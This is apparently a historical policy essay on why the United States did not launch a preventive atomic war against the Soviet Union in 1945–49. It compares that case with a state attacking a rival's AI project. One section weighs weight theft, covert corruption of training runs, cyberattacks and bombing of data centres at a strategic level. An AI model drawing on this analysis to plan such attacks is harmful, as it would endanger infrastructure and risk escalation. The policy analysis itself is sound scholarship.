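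Broiler followed in 1947 and was more exact. It called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. The United States did not have enough bombs for this when the work began, but did by the middle of 1948. Industry remained the main target, and the planners regarded civilian suffering as a bonus. Condit's official history, *JCS and National Policy*, records that the chiefs approved an outline of Broiler for planning purposes in March 1948, four months later than the date Gentile gives. The planners accepted the loss of Western Europe and the Middle East early in the war, and thought that a ground offensive to recover them would take at least ten months to prepare.

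Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations, objected to a slightly revised version that April. He argued that it would give up Western Europe without a struggle and let Moscow use the region's manpower and industry against the United States. He wanted a defence on the Rhine. Denfeld was also defending the navy's share of the budget, but his objection did not depend on that.

Crankshaft, another 1948 plan, had similar targets: refineries, aircraft factories, submarine docks, transport and command centres. The planners considered a massive attack on the Soviet people instead of industry, but decided against it because they did not know whether killing civilians would break the will to fight. Gentile writes that by 1948 planners hoped American and British troops could retreat in good order and hold the Rhine. In Condit's bleaker account of Halfmoon, the plan the chiefs approved that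 May, the occupation troops would fall back to the Rhine and then continue to French and Italian ports to be evacuated by sea.

In January 1949 the Joint Chiefs approved Trojan, the first war plan with a detailed target list. The planners wanted 133 bombs for seventy cities and thought the stockpile plus two months' production would be enough. By that estimate, the United States had enough bombs for its target list during the last seven months of the monopoly.

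Planners spent most of 1949 on the war plan Offtackle, which replaced Trojan that December, after the Soviet test. Condit gives it 292 atomic bombs in the first three months. Battle gives 220 bombs on 104 cities in the opening stage, and a briefing that Burr describes covered 123 cities and included conventional bombs. These figures probably come from different drafts and phases. General Dwight Eisenhower, then presiding over the Joint Chiefs, had asked the planners to hold the Rhine if they could, or at least a bridgehead on the continent. They concluded that the available forces were probably too small for either. The allies would have to invade Europe again about two years after the war began, with some 41 American divisions. Burr records that Vandenberg himself questioned the value of wrecking Soviet factories if the Red Army had already taken Europe.

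It is also doubtful that SAC could have carried out the bombing. Early in 1950 the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group estimated that Soviet defences would destroy half the bombers in daylight raids or a third at night, and found that SAC could support only a third of the sorties Offtackle required.

As historians describe them, none of these target lists singled out the Soviet atomic project. According to Njolstad, planners added a mission against Soviet atomic forces only after the 1949 test. The atomic bomb also suited cities better than isolated plants. The officers who evaluated Trojan pointed out that much of a bomb's destructive effect might be wasted on a single small target.

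### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 Forrestal, who had begun to doubt whether SAC could deliver the bomb, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. A committee of six officers from the three services, led by Lieutenant General Harmon of the air force, studied the question. The Joint Chiefs' *Harmon Report* (1949) reproduces their report, dated 12 May 1949, a little over three months before the Soviet test.

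Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, examined Trojan's opening phase, an attack on seventy cities in about thirty days. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the chiefs had another group studying the chances of delivery. They also assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. They had planned to calculate the damage factory by factory, but American intelligence knew too little about the plants in most of the cities. They therefore studied a few industries closely and estimated the damage to the rest from the area the bombs would destroy.

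On these assumptions, the Soviet Union would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its industrial capacity, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most, and the air force would soon run short of aviation fuel. Steelmaking capacity would probably fall by nearly half, but this would affect the army only slowly. Losses of synthetic rubber would not matter much in the first year. As many as 2.7 million people would die, and another four million would be casualties, out of 28 million in the seventy cities. The committee expected about half the deaths and damage if only half the bombs arrived.

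The committee did not think this would make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' hold on the country. For most Soviet citizens, the bombing would "validate Soviet propaganda against foreign powers", increase resentment of the United States and strengthen the will to fight. It would also cause a psychological crisis, but the allies could exploit this only if their armies and propagandists acted quickly, and they had no army that could do so.

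Harmon and colleagues still called the atomic offensive the only means of quickly doing serious damage to Soviet war-making capacity, and they wanted to prepare to use as many bombs as possible early in a war. But they were considering a war that the Soviet Union had already started, in which bombing would save American lives later. The same estimates are discouraging for a government deciding whether to start a war.

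When the chiefs forwarded the report, they accepted it in general but described its findings on morale as "informed opinions" about a matter that nobody could evaluate firmly. That description was fair, because the committee relied on studies of the Soviet people and interviews with experts, and there had never been an atomic attack on seventy cities to show how survivors would react. Its estimates of physical damage are better supported, and they are enough to show that a preventive attack would have left the Soviet Union able to fight.

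A surprise attack would not have done much better with the same bombs, because the committee had already assumed that all of them would arrive. Surprise would have helped the bombers get through and caught the Soviet army before it mobilised. It would not have stopped the atomic project unless the bombs happened to hit the right plants or the war ended with the plants under foreign control. In November 1948 Truman had approved a policy paper under which the chiefs did not have to plan for unconditional surrender or for occupying Soviet territory. A war that ended without either might have left Stalin's government in power and its surviving physicists at work.

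### Western Europe as the Soviet deterrent

The committee's most important finding for deterrence was that the bombing would not have seriously impaired the Red Army's ability to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Soviet forces would have weakened later, as fuel and equipment ran down. American intelligence thought that the heaviest Soviet ground fighting might last about ninety days, by which time the Red Army could hold Western Europe, Scandinavia and Italy except for Sicily.

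Soviet troops in Germany gave Stalin a deterrent four years before he had a bomb, without his having to make a threat. Although he could not attack American cities, he could occupy Paris, and the United States had no quick way to retake it. Even if American bombers had ruined dozens of Soviet cities, the United States would still have lost the countries it most wanted to protect. Conquest would also have helped the Soviet Union repair the damage. Harmon's committee thought that occupied territory could partly relieve the Soviet steel shortage, although this would take more than a year.

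The risk of a Soviet advance west also explains why Washington could not have kept a strike small. If American bombers had attacked only the Chelyabinsk reactor, Stalin might have hesitated to march west and start a world war, but Washington could not have relied on that. The United States would have risked losing Europe to delay one project. A larger attack would have carried the same risk and removed any reason for Stalin to hold back.

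The Red Army may have been weaker than it looked. Battle gives 175 Soviet and 75 East European divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 Western ones. Such counts treat all divisions as equally large and ready, which is unlikely. But deterrence depends on what the other side believes, and American officers repeatedly assumed in their plans that they would lose most of the continent.

### Ways of attacking an AI project

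Harmful acts against an AI project range from theft to bombing, with covert sabotage and disruptive cyberattacks in between. The more severe ones generally delay the rival longer, but all of them would probably leave much of the project intact.

A spy who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, and its owner can carry on training the next model. Theft therefore helps a state that is behind to catch up without slowing the leader. It is still the most direct answer to a rival's lead, as it was for the Soviet Union when Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the theft of weights among the main dangers to American data centres abroad, because it could speed up rivals, China above all. Thieves can also take hardware, since some advanced chips are small enough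 to smuggle.

A leader that fears being overtaken gains less from theft. It might learn how far the rival has got, which could calm or alarm it, but the theft would not set the rival back. Stolen weights also lose their value quickly when the leading companies replace their models every few months.

Covert sabotage delays the victim. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer loses the work done since the last sound copy of the model. The delay could be a few weeks if the developer notices soon, but much longer if its researchers spend months blaming their own methods. The developer would keep its knowledge and nearly all its chips. The saboteur would have trouble judging the effect, because the evidence is inside the rival's laboratory. It might relax too soon if it overestimated the damage, or escalate if it underestimated it.

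A cyberattack can shut down data centres at several sites at once, but the victim will know that something has happened. If the attack damages no equipment, the victim can usually restore its systems from backups, and it will find and close the weakness that let the attackers in. Damaged machinery would take longer to repair. Either way, the delay is likely to be short compared with the time needed to build a new site.

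A cyberattack on an AI project could be mistaken for an attack on nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could help an adversary threaten a nuclear power's command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders to their forces. A government that finds intruders in its networks may not know whether they are targeting an AI laboratory or its missiles, and it has to consider the worst case even if the attacker was only after the laboratory.

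Bombing would set a project back furthest because it can destroy the building, the chips and the power equipment together, and all three are hard to replace. Brookings reports that in parts of the United States a new site can wait years for a grid connection, and that key components and skilled builders are scarce. A country that lost its largest training sites might need a year or more to replace them, though a government that treated the work as a wartime emergency could do it faster.

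Copies of the weights stored elsewhere would survive a strike, as would researchers who were not in the building, the methods they had worked out, and chips at other sites. Companies increasingly use their chips to answer customers' questions instead of training new models, and they put many of these chips near the customers. A government under attack could order companies to stop serving the public and turn the chips over to research. These scattered chips would be a poor substitute for one large cluster, because training a very large model works best when thousands of chips can exchange data quickly, but they would allow the project to continue.

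The Soviet project of 1949 was more vulnerable to a strike than a modern AI project. It relied on a single reactor for its plutonium and used its only bomb's worth in the test. An AI project that depended on a single new data centre might be as vulnerable, but it would still have its software after a strike.

An attack may also change what the victim wants. Harmon's committee expected bombing to unite the Soviet people, and bombing a data centre could turn a commercial effort into a national one with more money and secrecy. Some accounts claim that Iraq's nuclear programme gained both after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. If a rival responded this way, delaying its project by a year would be worth less than it seemed.

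### What Iran's drones did in the Gulf

The best recent evidence about physical attacks comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in response to the American military operation Epic Fury. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power interruptions. The fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

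The strikes showed that a country with a far weaker air force than the United States could damage large data centres with drones, and that the damage could spread well beyond the point of impact. Brookings adds that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences are available but costly, and may not reliably stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

The strikes did not show that such attacks can stop an AI project. Brookings mentions no lost models or research delays and gives no repair time. The targets were commercial cloud sites, not laboratories on the verge of a breakthrough. Iran was already fighting the United States, so the episode does not show how a government would respond if a rival bombed its data centres in peacetime.

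Iran could reach Bahrain much more easily than it could reach the United States. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build data centres for the most advanced AI in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If companies build them, some of America's most valuable computing equipment will be within Iran's range. Iran could hold that equipment hostage in a crisis, as Stalin could hold Western Europe in 1949, though losing it would matter far less than losing Western Europe would have.

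### The risk of nuclear retaliation

In 1948 the Soviet Union could not have retaliated against an American attack with an atomic bomb. Today the United States and China can each retaliate against the other's cities with nuclear weapons. If a data centre in either country were bombed, that country's leaders would have to decide within hours whether more attacks were coming.

A nuclear-armed rival would probably not respond to the loss of one building with nuclear weapons. It might bomb data centres or military bases in return, and the exchange could then escalate in ways neither government intended. The danger rises with the severity of the attack, so the least risky measures also delay a rival least.

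Leaders have nevertheless run nuclear risks before, as in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so nuclear weapons do not make every confrontation impossible. The crisis is a weaker precedent for bombing, because President John Kennedy rejected the air strike that some of his advisers wanted and used a naval blockade instead. The missiles were also in Cuba, not on Soviet soil, and American aircraft had photographed them. Nikita Khrushchev could end the crisis by shipping them home in full view, but a government accused of being close to superintelligence would have nothing comparable to remove.

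Fearon's model gives a rough estimate of how much risk might be worth taking. Suppose again that the rival's chance of winning a war is about to jump from 0.1 to 0.5, that δ is 0.9, and that a nuclear exchange would cost fifty times the yearly stake. War is then worthwhile only if its expected cost is less than eight times the yearly stake. A strike that costs one yearly stake and may lead to a nuclear exchange is still worthwhile if the chance of an exchange is below about one in seven, which is an alarmingly large risk.

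The result assumes that war settles the rivalry permanently. If a strike delays the rival by only a year, the attacker gains at most one year's stake. Even if the strike itself caused the attacker no losses, it would then be worth making only if the chance of a nuclear exchange were below one in fifty. The weights, the knowledge and many of the chips would probably survive, so the one-year case is closer to the choice a government would face.

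The case for risking a strike is strongest when the rival's project threatens a state's nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make a missile defence leak-proof. A government that expected this soon would see waiting as dangerous too, because it might lose its ability to retaliate. Before striking, it would have to be confident that the rival was close and that bombing would stop it. In 1949 the CIA was wrong about how close the Soviets were to a bomb, and the Harmon Report gave little reason to think that bombing would have stopped them.

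## Presidents, the public and the rule against striking first

Weak American forces and an exposed Western Europe would have given even a government without scruples good reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. Many historians think that scruples mattered too. Truman disliked the bomb, a civilian agency held the stockpile, voters wanted soldiers home and taxes down, and most Americans believed that their country did not start wars. All of these restraints discouraged an attack, so it is hard to tell how much effect each one had.

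### Truman's dislike of the bomb

In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) argues that Truman was possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the twentieth century. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his permission, citing the horror of killing so many people. According to Ross, Wellerstein thinks Truman had only then fully grasped what he had authorised, but does not quite call this regret.

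The best evidence for the monopoly years is the diary of David Lilienthal, who by then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In the spring of 1948 Truman told the commissioners that he did not want to use atomic bombs again, "ever". In May, after they described the new designs tested at Eniwetok, he said there would be "enough to wipe out a good part of the world". Truman's memoir contains the line "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", but it was published years later and is weaker evidence than the diary, where Lilienthal recorded the May conversation the same evening.

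Lilienthal was not a neutral witness, however, because he wanted his commission to keep the bombs, and a president who hated the weapons helped his case. Truman may also have told the commissioners what they wanted to hear, though he was just as blunt with military men that July.

Truman approved the 1948 tests and later the hydrogen bomb. In September 1948 he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order an atomic attack, but that nobody should doubt he would do it if necessary. He seems to have been willing to use the bomb in a war the Soviets began, but not to begin one himself. But the remarks Lilienthal recorded were about using the bomb, not about preventive war. *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (Silverstone 2003) finds that Truman never publicly addressed preventive war during the monopoly. It also reports the judgement of McGeorge Bundy, a later national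 security adviser, that Truman expected decisive American superiority to last for years. Truman would very probably have refused a preventive war, but nobody seems to have made him decide.

### Who held the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed the president to transfer atomic bombs to the armed forces. Truman instead assigned the stockpile to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1947, and the military spent the next year trying to get it back. On 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Berlin blockade, Forrestal brought a formal request for custody to the White House. The Joint Chiefs and the three service secretaries supported it.

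According to Wellerstein, Forrestal wanted the services to hold the bombs because divided control could cause confusion and delay after a surprise attack, and because the men who might have to use the bomb needed to handle it beforehand. The services could also disperse the bombs so that they were ready if the president approved their use, and their experience would help the designers. These were sensible arguments, but the meeting went badly. Stuart Symington, the air force secretary, compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves by listening to salesmen. Truman replied that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it served to kill women, children and unarmed people. Kenneth Royall, the army secretary, complained that it made no sense to spend 98 per cent of the atomic energy budget on weapons if nobody was going to use them. "This is no time to be juggling an atom bomb around,"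 Truman said at the end. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

Civilian custody made an unauthorised attack almost impossible. Commanders had no bombs, and they needed one presidential order to get them and another to drop them. Custody would also have slowed any attack the president wanted, because crews had little practice with the bombs.

Custody of the bomb did not restrain Truman himself. In September 1948 he tacitly approved NSC 30, a secret policy paper that left the decision to use atomic weapons in a war to the president alone. NSC 30 did not rule out using the bomb, on the grounds that any hint of American reluctance might tempt Moscow into aggression. It covered the use of the bomb once a war had begun and did not settle whether the United States might start one.

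Silverstone, drawing on Buhite and Hamel, writes that Forrestal and Vandenberg recommended during the Berlin blockade that Truman consider carrying out Broiler with upwards of 100 bombs. That would have been the closest thing to a request for war in the monopoly years. The claim needs caution, because Broiler called for 34 bombs and the formal request that Wellerstein describes was for custody of the bombs. Truman's budget director, James Webb, did tell Lilienthal that September that Forrestal was pushing the president "to decide that atomic bombs will be used". This could mean using them if war came, which the services had been asking about since May. Either way, a war over Berlin would have been a response to a Soviet move, so it would not have been purely preventive.

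Truman made a limited concession in 1951, during the Korean War, when he transferred a small number of bombs to the military. Wellerstein, as summarised by Ross, argues that Truman did this because he was about to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, and wanted to show that he still supported the armed forces. The atomic monopoly had ended more than a year earlier.

### Demobilisation and the budget

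Some of the military weakness that made a preventive war unattractive came from the choices of American voters and politicians. About twelve million Americans were in uniform when the war ended, and their families wanted them back. By 1950 the number in uniform was about a million and a half. Truman held military spending well below what Forrestal and the chiefs asked for, because he wanted to balance the budget and doubted that war was near. Cuts continued after the Soviet atomic test. Air Force Magazine (1950), published by the Air Force Association, reported that a recent economy drive had removed 3,500 pilots from flying status or from the service.

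These decisions restrained Washington by leaving it without the army it would have needed to hold Western Europe while its bombers attacked, though preventing a preventive war was not their purpose. Truman could have asked Congress for that army but did not, and Congress would probably have refused. Silverstone points out that Truman also never began a crash programme to build the forces for a preventive war, although he put a good deal of effort into international control of the bomb.

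In September 1950, two months into the Korean War, Truman announced plans to increase the armed forces to nearly three million. The communist attack on South Korea had made a large army politically possible, but by then the Soviet Union had atomic bombs.

### The belief that Americans do not strike first

Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state at the time of Pearl Harbor, later remarked that democracies do not make preventive attacks "except with great difficulty". The Japanese attack strengthened this belief, since Americans now associated striking first with treachery. But it also showed airmen such as Anderson the danger of waiting.

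Henry Stimson, who as secretary of war had overseen the atomic bombing of Japan, rejected a preventive war on the Soviet Union after he left office. "Americans as conquerors would be tragically miscast," he said. His case shows that the rule against starting a war was separate from any rule against the bomb. The public also accepted the bombing of cities in a war that another country had started. In a Roper poll that *Fortune* published in November 1945, fewer than 5 per cent of Americans opposed the bombing of Japan, and 14 per cent would have preferred to begin with a demonstration on an unpopulated target (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

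The polls that asked most directly about attacking the Soviet Union came after the monopoly had ended. Silverstone and Gallup give the following results, in per cent:

| Date | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–14 July 1950 | "Do you think the United States should declare war on Russia now?" | 15 | 79 |
| August 1950 | Whether to use the atom bomb in Korea | 28 | 60 |
| 26–31 August 1954 | Whether to go to war with Russia now, while America still led in atomic and hydrogen bombs | 13 | 76 |

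Only the 1954 question included the argument for preventive war. The July 1950 question came when American troops were retreating in Korea, so some people may have opposed a second war because the first was going badly. None of these polls included a question about reasons, so the results don't separate people who thought a first strike immoral from people who feared Soviet bombs.

Trust in Moscow does not explain why most Americans rejected preventive war. In October 1954, two months after 76 per cent had rejected one, 64 per cent told Gallup that a major war with the Russians was bound to come sooner or later. By the logic of preventive war, many of them should have wanted to fight while the United States was ahead.

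The closest evidence on public support for war during the monopoly is a Gallup poll from late August 1947. Half of respondents wanted friendly terms with Russia without too many concessions, and 21 per cent wanted as little to do with the country as possible. The poll did not offer war as a choice, so it cannot show how many would have supported it.

Public opposition would also have been a weaker restraint once an attack had begun. NSC 68, the strategy paper of April 1950, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, though it warned that responsibility for the attack would be "morally corrosive". A more recent survey is consistent with the prediction that people would rally. In 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019), most of 3,000 respondents preferred not to strike North Korea, but over a third would approve if the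 president had ordered it. A president who expects the public to rally has less reason to be deterred by earlier polls.

### The Navy secretary and the general

On 25 August 1950 Francis Matthews, an Omaha lawyer who had attracted little notice in fifteen months as secretary of the navy, spoke at the 150th anniversary of the Boston naval shipyard. He recalled that the American revolutionaries had started a war with Britain and become "aggressors for freedom". He said Americans should now be willing to become "aggressors for peace", even if making other countries cooperate meant "instituting a war". Time put the audience at 100,000 and wrote that Matthews had taken the risk deliberately.

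The State Department quickly denied that Matthews had been stating American policy and said that Washington was against "instituting a war of any kind", Fay (1950) reported for the Associated Press. Matthews stood by his remarks but called them a personal opinion. The National Guardian (1950), a left-wing weekly hostile to the administration, reported that the Defense Department had cleared the speech, including its call for preventive war, but that the State Department had not. According to Silverstone, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, privately favoured preventive war.

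A few days later a reporter quoted General Orvil Anderson, still head of the Air War College, as saying that if he had the order he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". Vandenberg relieved him of command. Time later reported that Anderson's new command was a training wing for mechanics and riggers in Wichita Falls, Texas. Matthews kept his office until the following summer.

Truman spoke to the nation about Korea on the evening of 1 September. He listed eight American aims and, among them, rejected preventive war as "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States" (Truman Library, 1950).

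The administration had practical reasons for acting so firmly. The Newberry Sun's *White House Crackdown* (1950), a syndicated Washington column, reported that a cabinet-level endorsement of preventive war had helped European propagandists who were calling Americans warmongers. It also reported that Truman was tired of officers making foreign policy. That same week he had ordered MacArthur to withdraw a message about Formosa. According to the column, the White House had been receiving reports about the war college's lectures for some time, and another general, S. D. Grubbs, had called for a 36-hour ultimatum to Moscow during the Berlin blockade. A gossip column is weak evidence, but its account is consistent with the air force's long tolerance of Anderson's teaching.

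*What Are We Waiting For?* describes the mail Matthews received from Americans who agreed with him, including a marching song from a man in New York. It finds that many supporters thought atomic bombs could win a war outright and did not know how few there were.

Air Force Magazine partly defended Anderson in October. It compared the Soviet threat to a gunman in a frontier town who announces that he means to kill you, and mocked the tradition "not to kick until we have taken a good kicking". But it also wrote that it did not favour starting any wars, "even preventive ones". Since even a sympathetic magazine for airmen felt it had to add that, the norm evidently had some influence on what people would say in print, whatever they thought.

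### Was it principle or weakness?

Silverstone's *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) argues that a norm against preventive war had a "decisive restraining effect" on American policy. The book tests an argument by the political scientist Randall Schweller, who claimed in 1992 that only non-democracies had started preventive wars between great powers. Schweller reasoned that democratic citizens dislike the burdens of war and are repelled by unprovoked killing. His pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were hardly any democratic great powers for most of the period he covers, from Sparta to Nazi Germany.

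The opposing view is that leaders invoked morality to explain restraint that military weakness had already forced on them. Time's *Background For War* (September 1950) made the practical case. It estimated that the Soviets had between ten and sixty bombs, some hidden where Anderson could not hit them, and that the Red Army would overrun Europe while the two sides exchanged atomic attacks. It concluded that preventive war was "military nonsense", so the moral question "may not even arise". Silverstone's own 2003 paper concedes part of this, noting that before 1949 the shortage of bombs and bombers meant that America's moral limits "were never truly put to the test".

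If weakness prevented an attack, we would expect officials to have worked out what a preventive strike could achieve, found the answer discouraging, and used moral arguments only in speeches. If the norm against striking first prevented it, we would expect them to have objected on moral grounds in private too, and to have dropped the idea without estimating what a strike could achieve.

The private record suggests that the moral objections to striking first were not only for show. Truman made his July 1948 remarks in private, and NSC 68 was a secret paper when it called a surprise attack "repugnant to many Americans". But NSC 68 also argued that atomic bombing alone would not force the Kremlin to give in, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Eurasia. Because the moral and practical reasons both weighed against striking first, its drafters did not need to choose between them.

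The absence of calculations is better evidence for the norm. The joint war plans and the Harmon Report all started from a Soviet attack, and no surviving study from the monopoly years seems to assess whether a preventive attack would work. This suggests that senior officials had ruled one out before anyone calculated its chances, although those who expected the monopoly to last for many years also had little reason to order a study. The norm probably explains why officials so seldom considered whether an attack would work, and American military weakness means that a careful study would have found that it would not.

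A clean test of the norm against striking first would need a president who believed that an attack would succeed and that time was short, but who still refused for moral reasons that he gave in private. Truman never faced that choice. Eisenhower, who had far more bombs, came closer to facing it, but he rejected preventive war mainly on practical grounds. This counts against treating the norm as a general explanation of why presidents held back.

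The norm also looks weaker when people have a particular enemy in mind. Silverstone counts the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a preventive war, and 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House had voted to authorise it. In his survey of Americans that November, reported in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005), some 76 per cent agreed that the United States should not attack states that posed no imminent threat. But when asked about a country developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50 per cent supported force and 43 per cent opposed it. For an Iran suspected of developing nuclear weapons, 47 per cent supported force and 43 per cent opposed it. Republicans and conservatives mostly supported force, while Democrats and liberals mostly opposed it. The survey took place soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Americans of 1948 might have answered differently.

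### Restraints on an attack against an AI project

George Kennan, the diplomat who shaped the policy of containing the Soviet Union, thought a democracy could not fight a preventive war because too many people in several branches of government would have to take part in the decision. His argument is good for bombing seventy cities but poor for corrupting an AI training run, which a president could approve with a few advisers. American law requires the president to report covert operations to Congress, but in sensitive cases only a handful of members learn of them, and they cannot object in public. Voters can restrain a secret operation only through a leader's fear that it will leak.

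Truman's main moral objection would not apply either. He hated the bomb because it killed women and children, but sabotaging a data centre might kill nobody, and a missile strike at night might kill only a few technicians. A leader might feel the same revulsion at the prospect of the attack leading to nuclear war, but would have to imagine that outcome, whereas Truman had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

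Private companies own most of the likely targets, which could discourage a strike. Their data centres also serve hospitals, banks and customers in other countries, who would object strongly if service stopped. An American president would have to expect retaliation against American companies, which have legal resources and allies in Congress. But a company that expected to lose the race might welcome a delay to its Chinese competitor.

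Cyberweapons have no equivalent of Lilienthal's commission. Military and intelligence agencies build them, hold them and practise with them, as Forrestal wanted the services to do with the bomb. A serious attack still needs the president's approval, but no civilian agency with its own view has to hand over the weapons first. Much therefore depends on the president's character. If intelligence suggests that a rival is close to advanced AI, the president may have to decide within days.

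The 2026 polls in which most Americans say AI is developing too fast are no evidence that they would support an attack. Someone who wants AI slowed may want stricter rules for American companies or an agreement with China, and may fear war more than AI. Most Americans who expected a major war in 1954 did not want to start it. Pollsters would learn more by describing a Chinese project close to superintelligence and asking about sabotage and bombing separately. Silverstone's 2003 results suggest that support would rise if the question named the country and the danger.

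Chinese leaders do not have to win elections, and they can prevent public arguments like the one Matthews began. But they depend on colleagues and officers, who may punish a reckless gamble that fails. When the Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev in 1964, the Cuban missile crisis was among its complaints against him. A leader who has already purged his rivals has less to fear, but he may also have fewer people willing to tell him that the intelligence is wrong.

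## Allies, bases and consent

For most of the atomic monopoly, the United States could not have bombed the Soviet Union without British help. Its atomic bombers could not fly from American airfields to Soviet targets and back, and until January 1948 it was committed not to use the bomb against anyone without Britain's consent. The United States seems never to have asked Britain to consent to a preventive war, so nobody knows how Britain would have answered.

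### The British veto and how it ended

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, when Britain joined its atomic research to the much larger American project. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two countries would never use the bomb against each other or "against third parties without each other's consent". Editors at the U.S. State Department note that Britain therefore had to agree to the bombing of Japan. It did so in July 1945.

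Congress learned of the promise only in 1947, when Acheson described it to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to Duke's *United States Defence Bases in the United Kingdom*, Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called it "astounding" and "unthinkable", and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper told the secretary of state that it was "intolerable". The Bikini board was finishing its report at about the same time, and the first-strike law the board wanted would have conflicted with this written promise to ask the British first.

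That November Lovett, the under secretary of state, met the two senators. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records Lovett's explanation that the clause came partly from British fear of reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in a European war. Lovett wanted to scrap the clause and move most of Britain's uranium to Canada. Britain had been receiving half of all newly allocated ore since July 1946 and had built up 3,250 tons, far more than it could use, while the American programme was short of ore. Vandenberg said that if Lovett failed, he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain.

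Britain gave up the consent clause on 7 January 1948, when the American, British and Canadian governments adopted new arrangements known as the modus vivendi. The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) quotes the sentence that made their earlier atomic agreements "null and of no effect", with exceptions that did not include the consent clause. The new text did not mention use of the bomb. In return, the Americans agreed to share information in nine fields. Arneson acknowledges in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department review, that the Americans shared less than the British wanted. He also writes that the United States consistently obtained most of the uranium.

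In one negotiation, Britain gave up both its veto over use of the bomb and a large stock of a material the Americans needed. It probably did so mainly because it needed American money, although it also wanted atomic information for its own programme.

### Airfields in East Anglia

The need for airfields made the United States depend on Britain in a more practical way than the Quebec clause did. In the summer of 1946 Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American army air forces, came to England to see Arthur Tedder, the head of the Royal Air Force. The Americans had already approached France and Italy about bomber bases but had backed down over "political difficulties". Tedder agreed that the RAF would prepare four or five airfields in East Anglia by mid-1947 for American bombers to use in an emergency. An officer from the Manhattan District then came to supervise construction of assembly buildings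 and loading pits to fit the plutonium bomb.

*The American bomb in Britain* (2016) attributes the ease of this agreement to the trust between Spaatz and Tedder, who had worked together on the invasion of Normandy. Neither Parliament nor the press discussed the agreement. It also left open who would decide on an attack from British soil, an omission that British governments took years to correct.

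American planners thought that without the British Isles the allies would be reduced to a naval blockade and a few air attacks from Iceland and the Azores. But a B-29 flying from East Anglia could barely reach Moscow, and it could reach Kirov, about 500 miles further on, only on a one-way mission. The plutonium reactor near Chelyabinsk was several hundred miles beyond Kirov. British airfields would therefore have helped the Americans bomb the largest Soviet cities, but not the plant that a preventive attack most needed to destroy.

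American war planning in 1948 relied heavily on Britain. According to Duke, the Halfmoon plan called for ten groups of medium bombers overseas after a year of war, with three in Britain, two on Okinawa and five around Cairo and Suez, where Britain kept a garrison. Eight of the ten would have needed British cooperation. This reliance eased a little in 1949. Under the Trojan plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, long-range B-36s were to attack from American bases while older bombers used airfields closer to the Soviet Union.

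### The B-29s of July 1948

Four days after the Berlin blockade began, Ambassador Douglas asked whether Britain would accept American bombers. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, agreed in principle the same day. Before a small group of ministers took the decision, a British official pointed out that the Spaatz–Tedder arrangement seemed to have committed the country already, "a fact of which the Prime Minister does not appear aware". Sixty B-29s arrived in July and thirty more in August.

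The B-29s sent to Britain could not carry atomic bombs, but American officials implied that they might, and the B-29 was famous as the plane that had dropped the bomb. Duke finds that no bombers with the necessary modifications were based in Europe until the summer of 1949. Truman had also just refused to let the military hold the bombs, and Britain had no suitable place to store them. *The American bomb in Britain* calls the deployment "nuclear bluff".

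The B-29s could have dropped ordinary bombs, but it is unclear what effect they had beyond that. The blockade continued for another ten months. Duke thinks they probably helped deter Stalin from interfering with the airlift, but without Soviet evidence this is a guess.

Forrestal also wanted to send the planes because, he wrote in his diary, they "would become somewhat of an accepted fixture" once there, whereas the British might change their minds if Europe became more dangerous. He evidently took a possible British refusal seriously, and expected Britain to find it harder to remove bombers than to turn them away. He was right that the planes would become a fixture. In August the American air force made its new division in Britain permanent, although ministers were still telling Parliament that nobody had decided how long the planes would stay. In February 1951 Attlee told Parliament that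 American units would remain as long as both governments thought this served their common defence (Hansard, 1951).

### Allies who pushed and allies who held back

Bevin had urged the Americans to expand the airlift and send bombers, because Britain had no effective heavy bomber force and feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe as it had after the First World War. In October 1948 Stafford Cripps, the chancellor of the exchequer, told Forrestal that Britain should be the main base for American power and that the chief offensive against Russia must come from the air. Both ministers were talking about a war that Stalin might start. Unlike Churchill, who was out of office and pressing for an ultimatum, they did not propose attacking first.

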